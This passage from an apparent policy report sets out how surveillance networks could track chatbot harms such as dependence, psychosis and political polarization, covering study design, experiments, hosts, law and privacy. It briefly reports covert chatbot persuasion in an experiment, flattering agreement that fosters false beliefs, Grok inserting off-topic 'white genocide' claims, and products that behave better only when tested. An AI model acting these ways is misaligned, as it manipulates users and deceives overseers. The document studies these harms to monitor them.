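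A sudden change to a model affects more people. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and some users reacted as if a friend had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one user who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch as a natural experiment and found large differences between posts in Japanese and English. But the study covers only posts from the first 48 hours, and people who posted were probably more upset than those who didn't.

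These posts are good evidence that some people were attached to the model, but they don't show whether GPT-4o had improved or damaged anyone's health. To find out, researchers would have needed to survey the same users before and after the switch, along with users of other chatbots. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after the backlash. Comparing paying users with free users could mislead, because the people most attached to a chatbot may be the most willing to pay for it.

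### Indicators that AI should not affect

The planners can also track something that chatbots shouldn't change, such as hay fever. If reports of hay fever at the sites rise as fast as reports of dependence, the likely cause is a change in reporting or in who visits.

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) applies this idea to speech. The researchers compared the use of words that ChatGPT favours with a combination of other words whose popularity had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. They chose comparison words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids, but acknowledge that ChatGPT might shift all language to some extent, which would make even those words a poor guide. For the same reason, hay fever is a safer comparison for a sentinel network than loneliness or sleep, which chatbots could easily affect.

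Another check is to pretend that the exposure began earlier. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studies programmers who adopted an AI coding tool. When the researchers set each adoption date 12 months earlier, the apparent effects vanished, as they should if the tool caused them. But the check can't show why people adopted the tool when they did. A programmer might have started using it because of a new project that would have changed their work anyway.

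### When one person's use affects another

Most of these methods assume that one person's exposure doesn't change another person's outcome. When it does, epidemiologists call this interference. Zhang and colleagues point out that when people give their time to AI companions, their friends and relatives lose company too.

Suppose loneliness rises from 20% to 25% among chatbot users because they withdraw from their friends, and from 20% to 23% among non-users because their friends have withdrawn. A study that compares the two groups finds a difference of only 2 percentage points, although chatbots have harmed both. Comparing whole schools or towns captures more of the total harm, since most of a teenager's friends attend the same school. It works less well when exposure reaches every school at once, as with AI-made posts.

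The treatment also differs from one user to the next. Two boys may use the same chatbot for an hour a day, one to practise French and the other to discuss killing himself. If a chatbot helps half of its users and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero. In two laboratory experiments, Lehmann and colleagues found no overall effect of AI on learning. Students who had AI do their exercises understood each topic less well, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. The planners should therefore analyse each purpose of use separately. They should also date each answer so that analysts can match it to the version in use.

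### Warning people before the cause is certain

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) treated the woman who believed she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. An article by UCSF (2026) describes three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom, just as one patient takes frequent showers when becoming manic. It could also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness that was already developing. UCSF and Stanford planned a study that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

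In the meantime, the psychiatrists advise doctors to ask patients about chatbot use. This is sensible under all three explanations, because heavy use is worth knowing about whether it is a cause or only a sign. Asking takes little time and is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a few well-documented cases are enough to justify it.

A public warning needs more evidence because it may frighten people away from something that helps them. The planners could require a rise that is still there after the data checks, appears in two sources with different weaknesses, and involves people whose problems began after the exposure. For the companion app, those sources might be the panel and the monthly cards from psychiatrists.

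They could also decide in advance how sure they need to be. Suppose a warning would prevent 400 cases of dependence if the app is to blame, and would make 2,000 people give up a harmless comfort if it isn't. If the planners consider one case as bad as ten people losing that comfort, they should issue the warning when:

p × 400 × 10 > (1 − p) × 2,000

Here p is the probability that the app is to blame. The warning is worthwhile once p exceeds one third, well short of proof.

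Forcing a company to withdraw a product would usually require stronger evidence, such as a comparison between places that got a feature at different times. But a fast, severe harm can justify a temporary withdrawal sooner, particularly if the company can easily reverse the withdrawal. For example, OpenAI couldn't have waited for a cohort study before withdrawing the flawed GPT-4o update of April 2025.

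After any warning, the planners should expect more open reports and rely on the panel to judge whether dependence itself has changed.

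## Where the disease model fails, with polarization as the main case

Disease surveillance counts people who are ill. This works for dependence, because a clinician can interview a dependent user and confirm the case. It doesn't work for polarization, which, like inequality, is a property of a population, so a voter who despises the other party can't be counted as a case of it.

### Measuring a divided population

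Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, distinguish three kinds of polarization:

- Attitude polarization is how extreme people's positions on disputed issues are.
- Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.
- Perceived issue polarization is how far apart people think the parties are on an issue.

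A simple measure of how divided a group is is the spread of its members' attitudes. Suppose five voters rate a new tax from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent), and their ratings are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. A year later the ratings are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation has risen from 14 to 21. The group is more divided, yet no voter moved by more than 10 points, and no single voter can be identified as a case of polarization.

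Researchers measure feelings with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 35 has a gap of 45. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in September 2025 and found an average gap of 47.5 points. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades.

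The planners' draft question was how many adults feel strong hostility towards a rival party's supporters. To count them, the planners would need a cut-off, such as a rating below 20. Suppose ratings of the other party follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 25. About 21.2% of adults then fall below 20. If every adult's rating drops by one point, the share rises only to 22.4%. Most adults were either already below the cut-off or are still above it, so their change does not affect the count.

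Comparing averages uses everybody's answer. With the usual 80% power and 5% error rate, the number of people needed in each wave of the survey is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / change²

Detecting a 1-point change when the standard deviation is 25 takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 1, or 9,800 people. Detecting the same change by counting hostile adults would take about 19,000.

At the $70 per questionnaire assumed earlier, a wave of 9,800 people would cost $686,000, and two waves a year would use more than two-thirds of the planners' $2 million. Detecting one year of the American trend, a change of 0.6 points, would take about 27,000 people per wave. A sample of 2,000 could reliably detect only shifts of about 2.2 points or more.

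Surveying the same people each time would cut the required sample from 9,800 to 1,960 if their answers correlate at 0.8 from one wave to the next. But the planners' panel consists of weekly chatbot users, and polarization involves the whole population, so they would also have to recruit people who don't use chatbots.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies have used AI for years to choose which posts people see, so experiments on these feeds are some of the best evidence of how big a shift AI could cause.

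Two of the largest experiments took place on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. In the first, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), some Facebook users saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from 54% to 36% of what these users saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a companion experiment in which Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first instead of those an algorithm had picked. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization.

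Later researchers worked without the platforms' help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. Stray and colleagues used an extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of these rankings favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties.

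| Study | People | Length | Effect on feelings about parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | Three months, 2020 | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Seven weeks, 2023 | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | One week, 2024 | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 points colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to six months, 2024–25 | Gap between parties about 1.5 points smaller |

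The 2020 result is a fairly strong null. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their main measures, which is 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. For affective polarization, they could have detected an effect of about half a point.

The later studies may have found effects because they changed the content of people's feeds, while Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts appeared. The later studies also reached different people. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only users with some politics in their feeds, and nearly a third of the posts these users saw were political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020. An effect of 2 points on X users who see a lot of politics could easily be half a point or less across all adults. But Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking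 for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues found that experiments that only remove an algorithm can miss its lasting effects. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right in their opinions on policy and current events, but users who switched the algorithm off didn't move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. So the null results from 2020 don't show that the feed had no effect on people when they first joined. Nyhan and colleagues likewise say their experiment can't capture effects that built up over years.

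The shift on X also didn't widen the gap in feelings between the parties. A network that used only the thermometer would have missed the shift, so the planners should ask about a few policy issues too.

### Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots can be very persuasive when people argue with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's agreement with a statement by nearly 12 points out of 100. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Including many facts worked better, although the methods that made models more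 persuasive also made them less accurate.

But these people were paid to have a political conversation with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. For a month before the experiment, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built for the study. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

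After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the idea mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. 40% of the group still never saw the message. Over eight weeks, the secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21.

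People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages but were no more persuaded, so the rarity of these messages wasn't the whole explanation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably a weak argument.

Such a campaign would be hard to detect with the planners' survey. Detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.85 points on the planners' scale, takes about 13,600 people per wave. If only half of adults used the chatbot, the average shift would halve and detecting it would take about 54,000 people per wave.

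But persuasion doesn't necessarily polarize people. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against what each person already thought, which tends to bring people's views closer together. A chatbot that agreed with everyone might move their views further apart. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that risked creating false beliefs and found that flattering agreement was the most common cause.

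The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to testing this but can't settle it. They gave a chatbot a party and an opinion, then had people discuss a political issue with it in up to four exchanges. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion. The gap between the parties was 5.3 points smaller among people whose chatbot shared only their opinion, and 3.1 points smaller among those whose chatbot shared only their party. Both differences had faded within about a month. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't show whether the fully agreeable one made people more hostile than no conversation would have. Future studies should include that comparison, which matters most for ordinary chatbots.

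Given this evidence, the planners should expect AI to shift feelings between parties by perhaps a point or two over a few months, but they should be much less confident about the effect over ten years.

### What a network could still do about polarization

The planners could treat polarization as an indicator, as economists treat inflation. Every six months they would publish the average rating of each party, the spread of opinion on several issues, and the margin of error. The cheapest way to collect this data is to pay for a few questions in an existing large survey. A sudden 5-point change would show up clearly, but it would be larger than the effects these experiments found in ordinary use, so the planners should first check for causes other than AI, such as an election or a political scandal.

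Monitoring the chatbots' output directly would give much faster warning. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Test accounts that asked about baseball every day could have recorded this almost at once. Velez and colleagues recommend independent checks of this kind, because even covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes.

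The planners could also ask users whether their chatbot seems to be trying to persuade them. People in the secret campaign were 0.128 standard deviations more likely to think so. This difference is small but nearly four times the effect on their opinions, and a survey could detect it with about 960 users per wave. A news story about biased chatbots would raise suspicion too, so the planners should treat a rise as a reason to inspect the chatbot's answers.

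Finally, they could track how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. If these shares rose tenfold, the experiments on open persuasion would become much more relevant.

None of this would show how much of any rise in polarization was caused by AI. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts decline to give an estimate when experts can't agree on one or when its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The planners will often have to decline to give one for polarization.

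### Other kinds of surveillance

The comparison with flu fails in five more ways, which also apply to dependence and misinformation. These problems are less serious than they look, because public health agencies face many of them when monitoring chronic diseases, air pollution and drug use.

| What flu surveillance can usually rely on | Where surveillance manages without it |
|---|---|
| Outbreaks reach some places before others | Chronic disease: diabetes doesn't travel from city to city |
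| Many people haven't been exposed | Air pollution: everyone breathes the air |
| A laboratory test confirms a case | Drug use: a urine test can detect a drug but not an addiction |
| People agree that the outcome is bad | Drug use: people disagree about cannabis and alcohol |
| The cause can't respond to being measured | Air pollution: car makers have cheated on emissions tests |

### A new model reaches every site at once

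If flu reaches one city in November, hospitals elsewhere may have a few weeks to prepare. A chatbot update can reach every city on the same day, so no site can warn the others.

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a program that the software company Epic supplied to many US hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, they found that it had identified only 33% of the stays with sepsis, and that only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Other hospitals may have had the same problem at the same time, but each could see only its own alerts.

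The best reply is that a shared product also makes one good site more useful. If researchers find a fault in a program in Michigan, they have a strong reason to check every hospital that uses it, whereas a flu outbreak in Michigan reveals little about whether there is one in Texas. Unlike a virus, a bad version can also be withdrawn from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Sites still need to differ, because the same product can behave differently in different places. The same paper describes a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.931 in tests at the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, but 0.815 at a third. It had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one of them. Doctors at a single hospital couldn't have discovered this.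 The paper therefore recommends choosing sentinel sites with different patients, working conditions and resources.

Harm may also appear earlier in some groups than in others. A lonely teenager may get into trouble with an update months before an office worker does, even though both receive it on the same day. This is another reason to have sites for high-risk groups. Because everyone gets the update at once, planners lose the geographic warning that flu surveillance offers, but they can still measure trends, as cancer registries do.

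### Hardly anyone is unexposed

When nearly everyone is exposed, few people are left for comparison. Suppose 95% of adults see political material made by AI. A survey of 2,000 adults would then include only 100 who don't. If feelings towards a rival party have a standard deviation of 25 points, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 7 points for the survey to detect the difference reliably. If half of adults were unexposed, a difference of about 3 points would be enough. The 100 unexposed adults would also be unusual. Many might avoid the news altogether, which could explain their feelings better than AI does.

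Air pollution researchers have the same problem because nobody breathes perfectly clean air, so they compare people exposed to more pollution with people exposed to less. The planners could divide the 2,000 adults into thirds by how much AI-made political material they see. The survey could then detect a difference of about 4 points between the highest and lowest thirds, if the planners could measure exposure well.

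The comparison with pollution is also limited, because smog changes with the wind, which gives researchers natural comparisons between districts that AI doesn't offer. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* suggests comparing countries with different rules, such as China's requirement that companies let users opt out of recommendation systems. But China and its neighbours differ in many other ways, and a handful of countries is a small sample. The paper also notes that more AI may not always be worse. If moderate use helps people and heavy use harms them, the highest and lowest thirds could look equally healthy, so the planners should report the middle third as well.

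This failure of the disease model is serious for ambient exposure, and the reply to it only partly succeeds. It matters less for dependence, where planners can compare users of different products.

### No laboratory test settles a case

A positive flu test shows that a patient is infected and also identifies the virus responsible. No test does either job for AI harms.

Disease surveillance often lacks a test for the illness itself. Surveys of drug use identify addiction by asking about lost control and damage to people's lives, criteria similar to those in the planners' definition of chatbot dependence. Even where a measurement exists, experts have to choose a cut-off. In 2017, US heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, and millions of Americans became cases without any change in their health. Blood pressure surveillance continued because analysts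 could apply either threshold to the stored readings.

A harder problem to get around is that clinicians can't identify the cause in an individual patient. They can confirm that a girl has depression, but no blood test or interview can prove that a chatbot caused it. Chronic diseases present the same difficulty. A biopsy can confirm a patient's lung cancer but can't show whether smoking caused it. Researchers established the link between smoking and lung cancer by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the planners would have to rely on similar comparisons for depression and loneliness.

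So the network should never publish a count of "depressions caused by AI" based on individual diagnoses. It could publish how common depression is among different kinds of users and leave estimates of the share due to AI to separate studies.

### People disagree about whether the outcome is a harm

People agree that flu is harmful, but they disagree about whether some effects of AI are. Some see an AI companion as a comfort, while others see it as a sad replacement for friends. The disagreement is sharper over polarization. Stray and colleagues write that disagreement and conflict are a normal part of democracy, and that the trouble starts when strong loyalty to one side combines with hostility to the other. They also acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that such hostility leads to political violence or weakens support for democratic norms. A voter who thinks the other party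 is dangerous may regard coldness towards it as good judgment.

A fall in polarization is not always clearly good. When people in Kim and colleagues' experiment talked to an ally who disagreed with them, the gap between their feelings towards the parties shrank, mainly because they felt colder towards their own side. If that happened across a country, measured polarization would fall while people liked politicians less than before.

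Drug surveys report how many people use cannabis and, separately, how many are addicted to it. People who disagree about legalising cannabis can use the same figures. The planners could likewise publish people's ratings of both parties and the gap between them, without calling any particular level healthy. If opinion moved to the right, as it did among some users of X, they would report how far it moved and let readers decide whether to be alarmed.

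This won't remove every dispute, because choosing what to measure involves a judgment about what matters. It also doesn't help officials who must decide whether to act. The planners' definition of dependence relies partly on users' wish to cut back, but polarization has no equivalent, since few people try to be less hostile and fail.

### The company can change the product or the data

A flu virus mutates, but it doesn't become milder because the CDC is counting cases. A company, however, can change its product during a study, whether or not it intends to affect the results.

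*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. An experiment running at the time found that users of the normal algorithm saw 40.9% less material from untrustworthy sources than users of a chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a different dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures that Meta later dropped.

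They don't accuse Meta of trying to influence the study, but they warn that a company could conceivably improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it, because companies don't have to announce such changes. According to Courthouse News, Meta said it had been open about the measures. The study's independent observer said Facebook had disclosed them publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ran on exactly the same dates, so its null result may also reflect an unusually calm version of Facebook.

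Pollution monitoring has dealt with deliberate cheating. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to measure products in ordinary use, without the company's help. Test accounts should look like real users and connect from many places. A company can't manipulate the surveys if it doesn't know who is answering them, and a browser extension can record what people see.

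If a company makes its chatbot safer for everyone because a network is monitoring it, the network has done some good, even if its trend data become harder to interpret. Planners should worry about improvements that last only as long as a study or reach only the accounts the company suspects are tests. They can look for these by varying the timing of their checks without notice and by comparing chats from test accounts with chats donated by real users.

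Outside measurement has gaps, though. Stray and colleagues' extension worked on desktop computers but couldn't change feeds in phone apps. Outsiders can also lose access. Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less transparent, and that Facebook's last update to the dataset they had used to detect the change in its feed was in 2022.

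## Deciding who runs the network and how it gets data

Whether a network keeps its access to AI companies' data depends partly on which organization hosts it. A statistics office may be able to compel a business to provide data, while a university usually has to request it. The host must also be willing to publish figures that embarrass a company or a minister, and it needs funding for long enough to measure a trend.

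### Five possible hosts

The table gives rough judgments, which would vary between countries.

| Host | Independence | Legal power | Skill | Lasting funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | Often answers to a minister | Over doctors, rarely over AI companies | Clinics and case definitions | Fairly good, though epidemics compete for money |
| Statistics office | Often protected by law | Can often compel businesses to answer surveys | Sampling and confidentiality | Good |
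| AI safety institute | Often relies on companies' goodwill | Usually little | Testing models | Uncertain |
| University consortium | Good, if companies don't fund it | None, but EU law lets it apply for data | Studies of causes | Grants that last a few years |
| Industry body | Poor | Whatever its members agree to | Knows the products and has the records | Only while members pay |

The statistics office has the strongest case for running the network. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, under which the Office for National Statistics can require businesses to submit specific data. The office also receives regular totals from payment companies, an arrangement that could be a model for collecting weekly figures from chatbot companies. But statisticians aren't trained to treat patients or test chatbots.

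AI safety institutes have that second skill. Those in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, but only under voluntary agreements. Money is also a problem. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, puts the US institute's 2024 budget at $10 million.

The planners could split the work among several institutions. The statistics office would lead the network, run the panel and publish the results on dates fixed in advance, so that no minister could delay them. The health agency would run the clinic sites and receive open reports, the safety institute would run the test accounts, and universities would study causes. This would take more coordination than having a single host, but it probably wouldn't require a new agency. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) makes the same point about systems for reporting AI failures,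 which governments can start small and expand.

### Researcher access under EU law

If the invented country were in the EU, its universities could apply for OpenAI's internal data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists the new duties, which include assessing risks to society, undergoing annual audits and giving vetted researchers access to internal data. The duties start to apply in January 2027.

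It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only some of ChatGPT's users, and they think ordinary chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The planners need that reading to prevail, because someone who talks to ChatGPT every night out of loneliness may never search the web with it. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million users are outside these rules.

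*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, sets out seven criteria for applicants. They must belong to a research organisation, so a ministry couldn't apply by itself. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, study risks to society in the EU, and publish their results free of charge. Finally, they must show that the data and the period they want are necessary for their research, which would be hard to do for a weekly feed with no end date.

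The system has been slow to produce any data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had been approved by mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying, on the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on political content in Romania's 2024 election. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected their team's application, ruling that it failed five of the seven criteria. The team couldn't prove that they were university researchers because they had sent documents in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's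 lawyers and security staff from the start.

A separate part of Article 40 lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, obtain data that are already public. This helps with social media posts but does little for private chats. X has rejected about three-quarters of such requests, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns's blog, snurb.info.

### Laws on monitoring and incidents

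Other laws require companies to report harm without waiting for a researcher to ask.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Scale of harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Individual and larger | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Makers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, plus monitoring of their own products | Individual and larger | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
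| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | Mostly catastrophic | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar developers | Safety incidents | Mostly catastrophic | Starts in 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Individual | First reports due in July 2027 |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment delays the chapter that sets the rules for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they will have little effect until the rules defining which systems are high-risk apply. An updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows those rules starting in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.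 Even then, most chatbots would not count as high-risk.

The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of products built on a company's own model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI inside the largest platforms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will receive serious-incident reports from these companies, so a network would have one office to ask instead of 27 governments. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths and serious damage to health, but it would probably not cover a man slowly losing his friends because of a chatbot.

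EU officials have so far concentrated on larger dangers. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and changes to their security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Members of an official advisory forum discussed AI companions that month, but only as a possible topic for future work.

The two American laws on advanced models are narrower. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so even a million cases of dependence would not qualify. From 2027, the state's emergency office must send legislators an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, but it is unlikely to contain anything the planners could use.

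California's SB 243, passed in 2025, comes closest to covering the harms that sentinel networks would monitor. It requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often their companion chatbots referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The count has no denominator, and it would also rise if chatbots got better at noticing distress.

None of these laws would supply the data the network needs most, which are weekly user counts for each chatbot, by age and purpose, and the release date of each update. The planners' government could require this data from any company with at least 100,000 weekly users in the country, a threshold low enough to include popular companion apps. Stein and colleagues suggest asking for similar data but warn that regional figures could show competitors where demand is unmet, so the host might keep those figures confidential. Gailmard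 and colleagues recommend making reports of harm compulsory only for a few clearly defined, severe events, because broad or vague duties can overwhelm officials with poor reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

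On similar terms, a network could place an analyst at each large company to check classifiers and run the planners' programs. The contract should exempt the regular totals from redaction and delay. No law requires a company to continue the arrangement, so the planners shouldn't rely on it as their only source of trend data.

### What privacy costs

The network should know as little about individuals as it can, but each safeguard makes some analysis harder.

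A network can protect patients' privacy by collecting only necessary data, such as an age band instead of a birthday. But analysts then can't easily tell whether a psychiatrist's card and a relative's report describe the same patient, which they need to know to estimate how many cases both sources missed. A separate office could hold the names and pass on only the number of matches, but someone could steal the names from that office.

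Companies can supply totals instead of conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does. The planners would see how many users a classifier flagged each week but not whether it flagged the same people in March and April. They also could not apply a revised definition to old chats, as they can with stored questionnaire answers.

Small totals can still identify people. If a report shows one dependent user over 80 in a small town, the neighbours may guess who it is. Statisticians therefore hide any count below a minimum, often 5 or 10. With a minimum of 10, the panel's 20 confirmed cases could appear as a national total, but splitting them into five age bands would leave about four in each, and the planners would have to hide most or all of the bands. Psychiatrists might report only two or three psychotic episodes a month on their cards, so only the yearly total could appear. Hiding a single number isn't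 always enough. If a clinic reports 26 cases, with 12 among patients under 30 and 11 among those aged 30 to 59, anyone can subtract to find the hidden count of 3 among those 60 and over. The clinic must hide a second number or merge two groups.

Finally, the data can stay with the companies, which would run the planners' programs themselves, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel System. This protects the chats well. But analysts can't read an odd record to check whether the program processed it incorrectly, and every follow-up question requires another run by the companies. The companies also learn what the planners are looking for.

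### Should officials track what people believe?

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, want governments to monitor deployed AI but warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom. The objection isn't only about privacy, because a state that keeps a list of false beliefs has to decide which opinions are errors, and a later government could add its critics' opinions to the list. People who suspect that officials are counting misinformed people may also stop asking a chatbot about vaccines or a war, even if nobody reads their messages.

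This argument is strong against searching company records for beliefs, since the users never agreed to it, but much weaker against a voluntary survey that keeps names away from officials. For decades, pollsters have asked people what they believe, and anyone can refuse to answer. The planners should therefore measure beliefs only through the panel and limit the doctors' list of false claims to those about health. A law should also bar police and ministers from seeing individual answers. Some people will still object to a state-funded count of false beliefs, and a country with weak courts would be wise to leave the count to universities.

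Projects that monitor misinformation have often lost political support. The US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, paused it three weeks later and dissolved it that August. Critics feared the government would decide what was true, while the department said the board had no power over speech. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false claims about elections, lost its founding director and research manager by mid-2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. Critics accused its researchers of helping the government censor people by flagging posts to social media companies, which the researchers denied.

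Other projects lost their data. Goanta and Iamnitchi mention that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and that X began charging high fees for access.

These cases suggest that the people who count false beliefs should have no part in removing posts. The network should also own at least one data source that no company can switch off, which is another reason to pay for the panel.

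### A one-page response plan

The table shows who should act on each signal. The deadlines are proposals, and each runs from the moment the network has the result.

| Signal | Who receives it | Deadline | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, poisoning or psychotic episode that may involve a chatbot | Duty doctor at the health agency | 24 hours | Contact whoever reported it, look for similar cases, alert the company |
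| A sudden change in test accounts or company totals after an update | AI safety institute, consumer regulator and the company | 24 hours | Repeat the tests and ask for a reversal; the regulator may order a temporary withdrawal if people are in danger |
| An alarm from clinics, schools or helplines | The network's analysts | One week | Check the data, then close the alarm or ask the health agency to investigate |
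| Estimated dependence of 1.5% or more among weekly users | Health ministry | Two weeks | Expand treatment, advise doctors |
| A rise that two different kinds of source link to one product | Health ministry and consumer regulator | Two weeks | Warn the public, press the company to change the product |
| More people believing a false health claim | Public health agency | One week | Publish a correction and show companies where their chatbots go wrong, but not ask who believes the claim or order anyone to delete posts |
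| A change in hostility between political parties | Everyone, through publication | Fixed dates, twice a year | No official action |
| A source that stops reporting or changes its method | Statistics office | One week | Announce the gap, arrange a replacement or an overlap |

If both the number of users and the harm per user are rising, Mengesha and colleagues recommend an urgent investigation and possibly new rules.

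Everyone who receives a signal should have to reply in writing within 30 days, even if they decide to do nothing. The statistics office would publish the reply beside the signal, without any details that could identify a patient.
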